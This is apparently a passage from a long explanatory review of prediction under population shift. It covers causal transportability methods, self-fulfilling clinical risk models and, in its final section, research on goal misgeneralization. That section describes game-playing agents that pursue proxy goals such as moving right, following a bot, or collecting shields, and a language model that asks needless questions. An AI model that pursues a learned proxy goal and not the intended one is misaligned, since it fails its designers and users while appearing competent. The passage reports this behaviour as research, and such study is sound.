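Suppose half of the patients smoke, and 30% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers have cancer, so 20% have it overall. Among aspirin users, 60% of those with cancer and 90% of those without it have no chest pain. The surgery estimator gives an aspirin user without pain a risk of 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 14%. If the source hospital prescribes aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers, that patient's actual risk is 21%, because most aspirin users there smoke. In a hospital with the opposite policy, it is 8%. An ordinary model trained at the source hospital would be accurate there but about 12 points too high in the other hospital, while the surgery estimator would be off by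 about 6 points in both.

A stable prediction can therefore be wrong in every population, because the 14% is the actual risk only where prescribing is unrelated to smoking. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, for some types of diagram, the surgery estimator has the smallest possible worst-case error across all the populations the diagram allows. This guarantee is valuable if the next hospital could be very different, but a developer who expects only small differences gives up some accuracy for protection that may not be needed.

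### When the surgery estimator can be computed

Smoking is an unmeasured common cause of aspirin use and cancer, but that isn't a problem here because aspirin doesn't affect cancer. Intensive care, however, does affect the risk of death, so if doctors send sicker patients there and the data don't record severity, the difference in death rates between intensive and ordinary care reflects both treatment and severity, and no formula can separate them.

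The method can avoid this problem if the treatment works entirely through a variable recorded in the data. Suppose a drug affects heart disease only by lowering cholesterol, and an unmeasured illness influences who gets the drug and who gets heart disease, but not cholesterol. No set of features gives a stable prediction in this case. The method can still produce one by taking the risk at a given cholesterol level for drug users and for nonusers, then averaging the two, weighted by each group's share of the source population.

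With the 46 pneumonia findings, the procedure would fail for a simpler reason. It can only intervene on recorded variables. If treatment isn't recorded, the arrow from S points directly to death, so the outcome's mechanism counts as unstable. Subbaswamy and colleagues' method can handle an unstable outcome by predicting it from its consequences, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from symptoms, but no finding on admission is a consequence of dying later. Even for a diagnosis, the method has to leave out how common the disease is. For a yes-or-no outcome, this amounts to treating disease and no disease as equally likely beforehand, so the results may rank patients usefully but aren't calibrated risks.

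Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the surgery estimator on simulated data that followed the cancer diagram, varying how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. They compared it with ordinary regression and with causal transfer learning, a method that looks for a stable set of features. Regression had the lowest error when the test population was close to the training ones, but its error grew quickly as the populations diverged, while the surgery estimator's error hardly changed. In 70% of the 500 repetitions, causal transfer learning kept all the features and was therefore no different from regression.

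They also predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, training on three seasons of a year and testing on the fourth. Nobody knew the true diagram, so they assumed one in which the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind change with the season. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better). Anchor regression protects against shifts up to a chosen size.

| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Surgery estimator |
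|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

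The surgery estimator did best in three of the eight tests, but its average error was slightly higher than that of ordinary regression (34.7 versus 33.9). Its worst result was also worse than regression's, even though the method is meant to limit errors in bad cases. The assumed diagram may have been wrong, or the seasons may not have differed enough for stability to help. Either way, the simulations are much better evidence for the method than the bike rental results.

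### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk of death under each option, P(y|x, do(t)), where t is the treatment. In the invented pneumonia example, intensive care lowers the risk from 18% to 6% for a patient with asthma and from 12% to 4% for one without. If only one bed is free, the patient with asthma benefits more from it, by 12 percentage points compared with 8. A model that predicts deaths under usual care would rank the two patients in the opposite order.

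The surgery estimator can involve the same quantity, since it also replaces the treatment mechanism with an intervention. But it is designed to give one prediction that holds in every hospital, and may drop a feature to do so. Choosing a treatment requires comparing predicted outcomes for the same patient under each option, including options doctors rarely choose for such patients.

Predicting a patient's risk separately for home and hospital care requires data that the pneumonia project didn't have. Cooper and colleagues planned to build these predictions from another study that covered both settings. They noted that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data, but would be unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home. Without such a trial, the data must record everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The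 data must also include similar patients treated in each setting. If doctors admit every patient with asthma, the records can't show how such patients do at home.

### When using the model changes the treatment

If a hospital had used the asthma rule to send people home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and anyone checking its accuracy would eventually have noticed. Other harmful models pass this check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy,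 so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumors. With radiotherapy, 50% of them survive six months, and without it 30% do. Patients with slow-growing tumors have a 70% chance either way. The model's AUC is about 0.60 when the patients with fast-growing tumors receive radiotherapy. If they stop receiving it, the AUC rises to 0.70, because the patients with a poor prognosis now do even worse. The model ranks patients better, but 20 more in every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors die within six months.

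Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise in other settings. They consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now uses a model with one yes-or-no feature to decide. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital treats only those with the better predicted outcome, the AUC never falls, however good or bad the model was to begin with. But the new policy harms the patients who lose treatment if the hospital used to treat everyone, and helps those who gain it if the hospital used to treat no one. The AUC can also fall because care has improved. When doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and they become harder to pick out.

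Calibration is more informative here. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients who now have a 30% chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if no patient's treatment changes or the change has no effect. Deploying a model that stays calibrated therefore hasn't helped patients. But poor calibration alone doesn't show harm, since giving patients a drug that prevents heart attacks also makes the original predictions wrong. And if the hospital refits the radiotherapy model to the new records, it will be calibrated again, because it will predict 30% survival, a figure that includes the harm.

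*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a similar hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival gets worse without it, and nobody learns whether the technology has improved enough to help them.

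*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines an especially clear case of this problem, in which doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support because of it. The patient dies whether or not the prediction was right, so the death can't show whether the patient would otherwise have recovered. Unlike a rejected tenant, who leaves no payment record with the landlord, the patient has a recorded outcome, which seems to confirm the prediction.

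The best test, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, is to give the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. Cooper and colleagues suggested much the same trial in 1997. The trial measures patients' outcomes instead of the accuracy of the predictions, so a model can't pass the test just because its predictions are self-fulfilling. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment provides weaker evidence, since other things in the hospital may have changed at the same time.

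### How much developers use these methods

Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, searched for methods that help a clinical prediction model work in new populations without later adjustment. They found 1,761 articles published up to September 2023 and included 18. Most of these relied on data alone, for example by training on several hospitals or by giving more weight to source patients who resemble the target population. About seven used methods that draw on causal knowledge, such as the surgery estimator. In their judgment, developers rarely use causal methods in practice, perhaps because few know about them, but they did not count how often developers do. Their search could also easily have missed papers that use different terms.

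The data-driven methods also have limits. Weighting corrects for a different mix of patients but not for a different treatment policy. In one study that Ploddi and colleagues describe, combining models from five health care databases improved ranking in a new database but left calibration poor. The causal methods rely on the strong assumption that the causal diagram is correct. Ploddi and colleagues call for comparisons of all these methods on simulated and real data.

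One causal method in the review uses only causes of the outcome as features, on the grounds that the chance of an effect given its cause is the same in any population. The pneumonia case shows that using only causes isn't enough. Asthma raises the risk of death in Caruana and colleagues' account, but its apparent effect changes sign with the treatment policy unless treatment is also a feature.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that current guidelines for validating prediction models cover only discrimination and calibration. They add that American and European drug regulators also plan to monitor medical AI after deployment mostly for predictive performance, which would not protect patients from a model like the one for radiotherapy.

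## Tests of the theory on data

Developers rarely use causal methods, possibly in part because the methods don't help on ordinary data. Many machine learning researchers expect a model that uses only an outcome's causes to lose less accuracy in a new population than a model that uses every available feature. They argue that causes tend to produce the outcome in the same way from place to place. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks and found no support for it.

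### Sixteen prediction tasks

The tasks are yes-or-no predictions from tabular data, such as whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed, votes or dies in the hospital. They cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, but none concerns credit or rent. Fourteen of them come from TableShift, a public collection of data sets for studying changes between populations. Each data set is already divided into groups, some used as the source population and the rest as the target. People are grouped by race in the diabetes task, for example, and by disability in a task on public health insurance.

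Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. The arguably causal features are these plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely.

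| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each set of features, the researchers trained many kinds of model, including tree ensembles and neural networks, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out source data. They then measured accuracy in the target population. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

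Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next. In seven tasks, models restricted to the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

A less accurate model could still be more stable, so Nastl and Hardt also compared how much accuracy each model lost between source and target. In seven tasks, the models with all features lost significantly less than those with only causal features. The models with only causal features lost less accuracy in just one task, hospital mortality, where the model predicted the same outcome for every patient.

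In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, meaning features caused by the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the target population. This is the most surprising result, because such features are the most likely to mislead in a new population. A model using only the anti-causal features did no better in the source population than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two of the five tasks it did extremely badly in the target.

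Specialized causal methods didn't help either. Some, such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), look for relationships that stay the same across several source populations. In the eight tasks with enough source populations to try them, none improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features.

### Were the causal features the right ones?

Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features by judgment and expected some mistakes, so they repeated the analysis with single features removed or added, and also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Subsets did significantly better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in the target rose when the skill the question tested was removed from the model's inputs, though that skill clearly affects the answer. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for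 this. The checks make it unlikely that a few misclassified features produced the main result, although 500 subsets are a tiny sample of the possibilities when a task has 7,491 features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make a stronger objection in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They looked at the three tasks where the causal features did worst compared with all the features: income, public insurance and voting. Many features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relationships with the outcome. For many of the other features, the relationship hardly changed. The researchers conclude that either the labels are wrong or unmeasured common causes distort the relationships.

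There are other explanations, though. A genuine cause can have an unstable relationship with the outcome when considered on its own, because it may be correlated with another cause, as seeing the advertisement was with age in the first section. Difficulty seeing was one of the unstable causal features in the insurance task, which separates people with disabilities from people without them. The group without disabilities therefore contains nobody who reports serious difficulty seeing, and this lack of overlap would cause trouble even with perfect labels.

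Better labels can't solve the problem of missing causes. The theoretical guarantee for a model that uses only causes holds only if the features include every direct cause of the outcome. Diabetes has direct causes other than sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Nastl and Hardt agree that their findings don't contradict the theory, and say that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs.

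The mechanism that produces the outcome may also differ between populations. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but much less in California. S would then have an arrow into the outcome, and no choice of features could guarantee that a prediction carries over.

These results are therefore good evidence against the rule of keeping only the recorded causes, but that rule doesn't follow from transportability theory. The theory's criterion is whether the features block every path from S to the outcome. A set of causes can fail this criterion even when a set that includes effects of the outcome meets it.

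### Were the shifts too mild?

A feature whose relationship with the outcome changes slightly can still be worth using. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the outcome depends on one causal feature, several features they call non-causal, and random noise. One target population is unchanged, and in the other the contribution of the non-causal features changes sign. As expected, the model with all the features predicts better than the model with only the causal feature in the first population and worse in the second.

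Suppose the contribution of the non-causal features has a variance of 1, the same as the noise, and is unrelated to the causal feature. The model with one feature then has a mean squared error of 2 in both targets, while the model with all the features has an error of 1 if nothing changes and 5 if the sign flips. Dropping the extra features reduces the error only if their contribution falls to less than half its original strength. However, the simulation's formula uses the "non-causal" features to calculate the outcome, so flipping their sign changes the outcome's mechanism. The simulation shows how a large shift affects a prediction, but it isn't an example of a stable mechanism.

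Nastl and Hardt accept this objection too, and in their own simulations causal features predict better than the full set only after a strong shift. If two populations overlap and differ only in the distribution of their features, the best possible predictor is the same in both, and a flexible model with all the features can come close to it. They suggest that many tabular tasks are roughly like this.

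They also suggest that causal methods might do better in some settings, such as predicting pneumonia deaths outside the hospital, where treatment is very different. The objection that the shifts were mild is therefore still valid, but it implies that causal methods are useful only when a developer has reason to expect a large change.

### The average and the worst case

According to the theory, the model that correctly describes how the causes produce the outcome has the smallest worst-case error of any model when the features may change in any way. It need not have the smallest error in a particular population. Each of Nastl and Hardt's tasks measures accuracy in the target that its data set provides, so the tasks can't refute a claim about the worst target.

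*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) provides some evidence for the distinction. It describes a method that uses an assumed causal graph to separate stable relationships from unstable ones. On real data sets, the method was about as accurate as its competitors on average, but its accuracy in its worst population was higher than any competitor's in theirs. The data sets included only a few populations, and accuracy may be much lower in others.

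This objection is correct, but it doesn't give most users of a risk score a reason to switch. A hospital usually wants a score that works for its own patients. A score that predicts survival for everyone is of little use to it, even with a guarantee on worst-case error across every imaginable hospital. Worst-case error matters more to a company that sells one score to hundreds of hospitals and can't check them all.

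### A few outcomes from the target

Sometimes a developer can get a small number of outcomes from the target population. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, including Bareinboim, ask when causal knowledge helps in that situation. They accept that ordinary models often beat causal ones on realistic data.

The main example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄. The numerical outcome Y equals X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and each symptom equals Y plus its own noise. Every noise term has variance 1. In the target population, an amount t is added to both causes and to the first symptom, while the mechanism of the second symptom stays the same.

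The best prediction in the source averages three equally good estimates of Y: the sum of the causes, the first symptom and the second symptom. Its mean squared error is 1/3. In the target, the first symptom is too high by t, so the average is too high by t/3 and the error is 1/3 + t²/9. In both populations, the error is 1 using the causes alone and 1/2 using the causes with the second symptom.

| Size of the shift (t) | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All features |
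|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best until t reaches about 1.2, and still beats using only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. This fits Nastl and Hardt's results well. The best stable model also includes a symptom, which using only causes would leave out.

A developer can't tell from source data alone which features will be stable in the target. Suppose the developer has two source populations that differ only in the first cause. Eight sets of features include this cause, and each gives the same predictions in both populations. Only two of the eight are stable in the target, because the second cause and the first symptom change there for the first time.

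Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing among such candidates. It fits one model to the source data for each set of features, then uses half of the target outcomes to fit a separate model and discards any candidate that differs too much from it. If no candidate is left, the procedure returns the model fitted to the target. Otherwise, it uses the other half of the target outcomes to combine the remaining candidates and repeatedly drops those that are far from the combination.

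They prove that the number of target outcomes needed depends on the margin, the difference in target error between the good and bad candidates. Halving the margin about doubles the number of outcomes the procedure needs. They also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better when choosing between two candidates. In the skin cancer example, the margin between the stable model and the model with all features is 0.83 when t is 3, but less than 0.01 when t is 1.2. Telling the two models apart would take over a hundred times as many outcomes when t is 1.2, though choosing the wrong one would add very little error.

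When the margin is large, the procedure can need considerably fewer target outcomes than a model fitted only to target data. Such a model needs more outcomes the more accurate it has to be, while the procedure needs a minimum number that depends on how many features there are, but not on how accurate the best candidate is. In simulations of the example, four target outcomes were enough to choose well when the shift was small or large. With medium shifts, the procedure did worse than the stable model, especially when it had many candidates. Eight outcomes greatly reduced this problem.

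The most relevant real data come from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarizing filters and sensors. Its causal structure is known because people built it. Kostin and colleagues trained models on three settings of the device and tested them on a fourth. The ordinary model trained on all the source data had the largest error, and a model restricted to features that appeared in every stable set did better. The new procedure had a low error using only a few outcomes from the fourth setting. Causal methods therefore outperformed an ordinary model on real data, but the experimenters had deliberately made the fourth setting very different from the other three.

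A second experiment, on the activity of ten genes, provides less evidence about causal knowledge. Tests for stability rejected every set of features, probably because many unmeasured influences affect the genes. Kostin and colleagues therefore gave the procedure all 512 possible sets, which amounts to using no causal knowledge. Their proofs also apply only to linear regression with bounded variables. The procedure also needs outcomes from the target population, and a landlord who rejects every applicant below a cut-off has none for those applicants.

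### Bounding the error without target outcomes

Without any outcomes from the target, the error there may not be identified, but the diagram and the source data can still limit it. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, show how to find the largest error a model could have in any target population consistent with both. The monotone bound for voucher holders was a simple version of this idea that needed only one line of arithmetic. Their method works for any diagram in which the variables take a limited number of values:

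1. Draw a selection diagram for each source population and the target.
2. Describe each mechanism as a mixture of simple types. If Y is a yes-or-no outcome with one yes-or-no cause X, there are only four types of people: those for whom Y is always yes, those for whom it is always no, those for whom it copies X, and those for whom it is the opposite of X. Any mechanism, however complicated its unmeasured influences, is equivalent to some mixture of the four.
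3. Keep only the mixtures that reproduce the source data. Wherever S doesn't point at a variable, require its mixture to be the same in the source and the target.
4. Search the remaining possibilities for the one that gives the model its largest error in the target.

The paper computes only the largest possible error, although searching for the smallest would give the other end of the range. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound is guaranteed to hold without more data or stronger assumptions.

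The number of types grows very quickly with the number of causes. An outcome with five yes-or-no causes has over four billion types. For larger problems, the paper therefore uses a procedure called Neural-TR, which represents the mechanisms with neural networks. Neural-TR estimates everything it can directly from the source data and searches only over the mechanisms that may have changed.

Colored digits are a good example because the search is simple enough to do by hand. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is five or more. Someone has colored each image red or green, and red goes with the higher digits in 90% of images in one source population and 80% in the other. In the target, the color may depend on the label in any way, so S points at color and at nothing else. Let e(y,c) be the model's error rate on images with label y and color c. This rate is the same in every population,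 because neither the digits nor the way color changes an image is different in the target. The only unknown is how often each label comes with each color, so the largest possible error is

Σy P(y) max_c e(y,c).

In the worst target, each label always appears with the color for which the model's error rate on that label is highest. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the smallest possible error. Here are some invented error rates for a model that relies partly on color.

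| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 5% | 60% |
| Less than five | 60% | 5% |

This model's error is 10.5% in the first source and 16% in the second, but it could be anywhere from 5% to 60% in the target.

Worst-case errors were even higher with real models. Jalaldoust and colleagues found that an ordinary model could be wrong about 95% of the time in the target. A model trained to do well in its worst source group could be wrong 90% of the time, and one trained with IRM 65%, although random guessing would be wrong only half the time. A model trained on gray images had a worst-case error of 25%, which is the lowest possible because a quarter of the images in the standard version of this task are deliberately mislabeled.

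A second procedure, Causal Robust Optimization, uses the same search to train a model. It finds the worst target for the current model, generates data from that target, and retrains the model to minimize its largest error on any data set generated so far. With the digits, the first artificial target linked green to the higher digits and the second linked red to them. By the third round the model had stopped using color, and its worst-case error was about 25%. Jalaldoust and colleagues warn against comparing this error directly with those of the other methods, because only their method received the diagram, which shows that color is unreliable.

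Another example supports the case against using only causes. The outcome has ten recorded causes and one unmeasured cause, and a model that uses the ten recorded causes is wrong 20% of the time in every population. The outcome also has an effect that copies it 90% of the time and copies another variable, W, the other 10%. A model that uses this effect alone is wrong 3% to 5% of the time in the two source populations and one target population.

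The example also shows that the search can underestimate the worst-case error. The paper reports a worst-case error of 5% for the best model, which uses only this effect. But the diagram allows a target where W always differs from the outcome, and the model would be wrong 10% of the time there. A gradual search can miss such a case because it can stop before it reaches the true maximum. A hospital that relied on the reported bound could then believe a score is safer than it is.

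### Limits on the size of a change

A selection diagram shows which mechanisms may differ but not by how much. In the skin cancer example, the diagram allows a shift of any size in the first symptom, so the error of the model with all the features has no upper limit. If the developer knows that t is at most 1, the error can't exceed 1/3 + 1/9, or about 0.44, and using all the features is safe.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* develops this kind of reasoning for the effects of interventions. It describes a method for finding a single map that turns the source's causal model into the target's, changing only the mechanisms that differ. If an exact map exists, it gives the effect of every intervention in the target at once, whereas the standard theory requires a separate formula for each. Sometimes each effect has a formula but no single map is right for all of them.

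When there is no exact map, the method finds the best approximate one and uses its remaining error to calculate an interval for each effect. It can do this even without data from the target if the analyst sets a limit on how much the mechanisms may differ. A hypothetical example in the paper is a respiratory therapy that worked in a city's hospitals and that somebody wants to introduce in a rural region with no data yet. The analyst could state how different the region's air quality and ages might be, and get a range for the therapy's effect that holds for every region within those limits.

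In tests on simulated data and one ecological data set, the intervals contained the true effect when the limit was large enough to cover the actual shift, but some were too wide to be informative. Where intervals were useful both with and without a stated direction of change, stating the expected direction in advance made them several times narrower. An analyst who gets the direction wrong can't rely on the narrower interval.

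### Where the diagram comes from

Both methods assume that the diagram is correct. If the analyst leaves out an arrow from S, the calculation excludes the populations in which the model would fail, and the analyst can't tell this from the result. For example, a developer who has only the first source of colored digits might assume that the link between color and label is stable. A model that relies entirely on color would then have a calculated target error of exactly 10%, but its real error could be 100%.

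Data are a poor substitute for causal knowledge here. Nastl and Hardt tried three algorithms that infer causes from data, which found any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, 1 of 14 and 1 of 6, respectively. One algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow belongs can add it. This makes the bound wider but safer, though adding too many arrows makes it useless. If S points at the outcome and nothing else limits how the outcome's mechanism may change, a classifier's error in the target could be anything from 0% to 100%. The abstraction method avoids this by limiting the size of the change, but the analyst must know that limit and have a trustworthy causal model of the source.

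In the voucher case, the doubtful arrow runs directly from S to missed rent. An analyst could calculate the bound with and without it. If only one result would justify rejecting an applicant, the landlord needs payment records from voucher holders below the cut-off to determine which result to use.

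## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens there. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. When the environment changes, the agent may get stuck or move at random. It may also keep its skills but use them to pursue something its designers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The learned objective (the goal the agent in effect pursues) can be wrong even when the training reward, unlike the spending label in the health care case, is correct.

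An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that stops working. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward by visiting colored spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing reward, even though its inputs included those losses. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

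### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 game levels that all had a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still crossed these levels skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

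This would not have been clear from the success rate alone. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. But the coin is often on the way to the end of the level, and a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5% of levels. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Shah and colleagues ran a better control by making the coin invisible to an agent they had trained in the same way. Its average reward hardly changed, so it must have been getting most of its coins by accident.

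It is harder to say which goal the agent had learned instead. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit its behavior, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favors "move right". But the system also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

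### Two goals that earn the same reward

The training levels leave half of the possible cases empty.

| | Agent reaches the end | Agent doesn't reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touches the coin | Reward | Never happens in training |
| Agent doesn't touch the coin | Never happens in training | No reward |

The reward could be for touching the coin, reaching the end, doing either, or doing both. These four rules agree on every case that occurs in training and disagree only on cases that don't. More levels of the same kind would not supply the missing cases, so the intended goal would remain unidentified after a billion levels, as it did after 100,000. Only levels on which the goals earn different rewards can identify it.

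In a selection diagram, S points to the position of the coin but not to the reward, because touching the coin gives the same reward wherever it is. A rule that predicts the reward from whether the agent touched the coin and whether it reached the end would therefore hold in the new levels if the training data covered all four combinations. The data lack this overlap, as they did for voucher holders who owe $210 after losing income, and to this extent the agent and the risk score have the same problem. More training levels with the coin at the end would not supply the missing cases, and neither would more years of records from a landlord who never accepts anyone below the cut-off.

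Game designers can test an agent much more easily than the landlord can test a risk score. They know which goal they intended and can easily put a coin in the middle of a level, whereas the landlord has to accept an applicant and wait to see whether they pay the rent.

The same ambiguity can arise without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables, in which the model asked the user for the missing values and then answered. The examples fit both the goal of asking for whatever is unknown and the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt had also told the model to answer once it had the values of all the variables, so the model asked a needless question despite having information that separated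 the two goals.

### When levels that separate the goals are rare

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then did well wherever the coin was. But in a maze game where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a large region before the agent stopped using the top right corner as a guide.

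Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, offer a definition that makes the number of such levels explicit. It compares an intended goal with a proxy goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every way of playing that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
- A level is distinguishing if some way of playing that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than a chosen amount, C.
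- A proxy-distinguishing shift is a change from training levels, of which a share α is distinguishing, to deployment levels, of which a larger share β is distinguishing. All the other levels are non-distinguishing.

In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0. The amount C also makes precise what counts as a low reward. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to get a low reward in the new environment, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it doesn't formally define "low".

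Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward over the training levels, but in practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, meaning that an agent pursuing the proxy earns less than the best possible reward on them. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average is at most 0.01 below the maximum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may therefore produce this agent. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.5 on each, its average reward in deployment is more than 0.45 below the best possible.

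The intended goal is identified in this example, since unlimited data from the 1% of levels that distinguish the two goals would show which one is intended. The agent still learns the wrong goal because it reduces performance in training so little. Kostin and colleagues' procedure also had trouble separating models with similar errors, but choosing the wrong model did little harm in the target population, whereas the wrong goal here greatly reduces performance after training.

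Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent collects apples for reward and loses reward when monsters catch it. Shields protect the agent but earn no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields was a good policy. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, didn't have this problem.

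### Training on levels with high regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, the training procedure can search for them. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets there. In minimax regret training, a second procedure called the adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and the mouse always goes straight to the top left corner. Its regret is 0 if the cheese is in that corner and close to 1 if the cheese is off its route. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes with cheese away from the corner until the mouse goes to the cheese, even if nobody knew beforehand that the corner was the proxy.

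Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if this method reduces an agent's worst-case regret to at most ε, the agent's average reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels it meets. Zero regret is possible in principle because an agent that can see the whole level could play every level perfectly. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. It also assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels, which is doubtful when the reward comes from a model trained on human choices.

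An adversary that selected mazes for low reward instead of high regret would be useless, because it could choose mazes where walls block every path to the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, about 80% of the mazes the adversary chose were typically unsolvable, and the agents failed even at ordinary mazes. Selecting for high regret doesn't favor unsolvable mazes, because their regret is zero.

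They compared ordinary and regret-based training in three maze games, with shares of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
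| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

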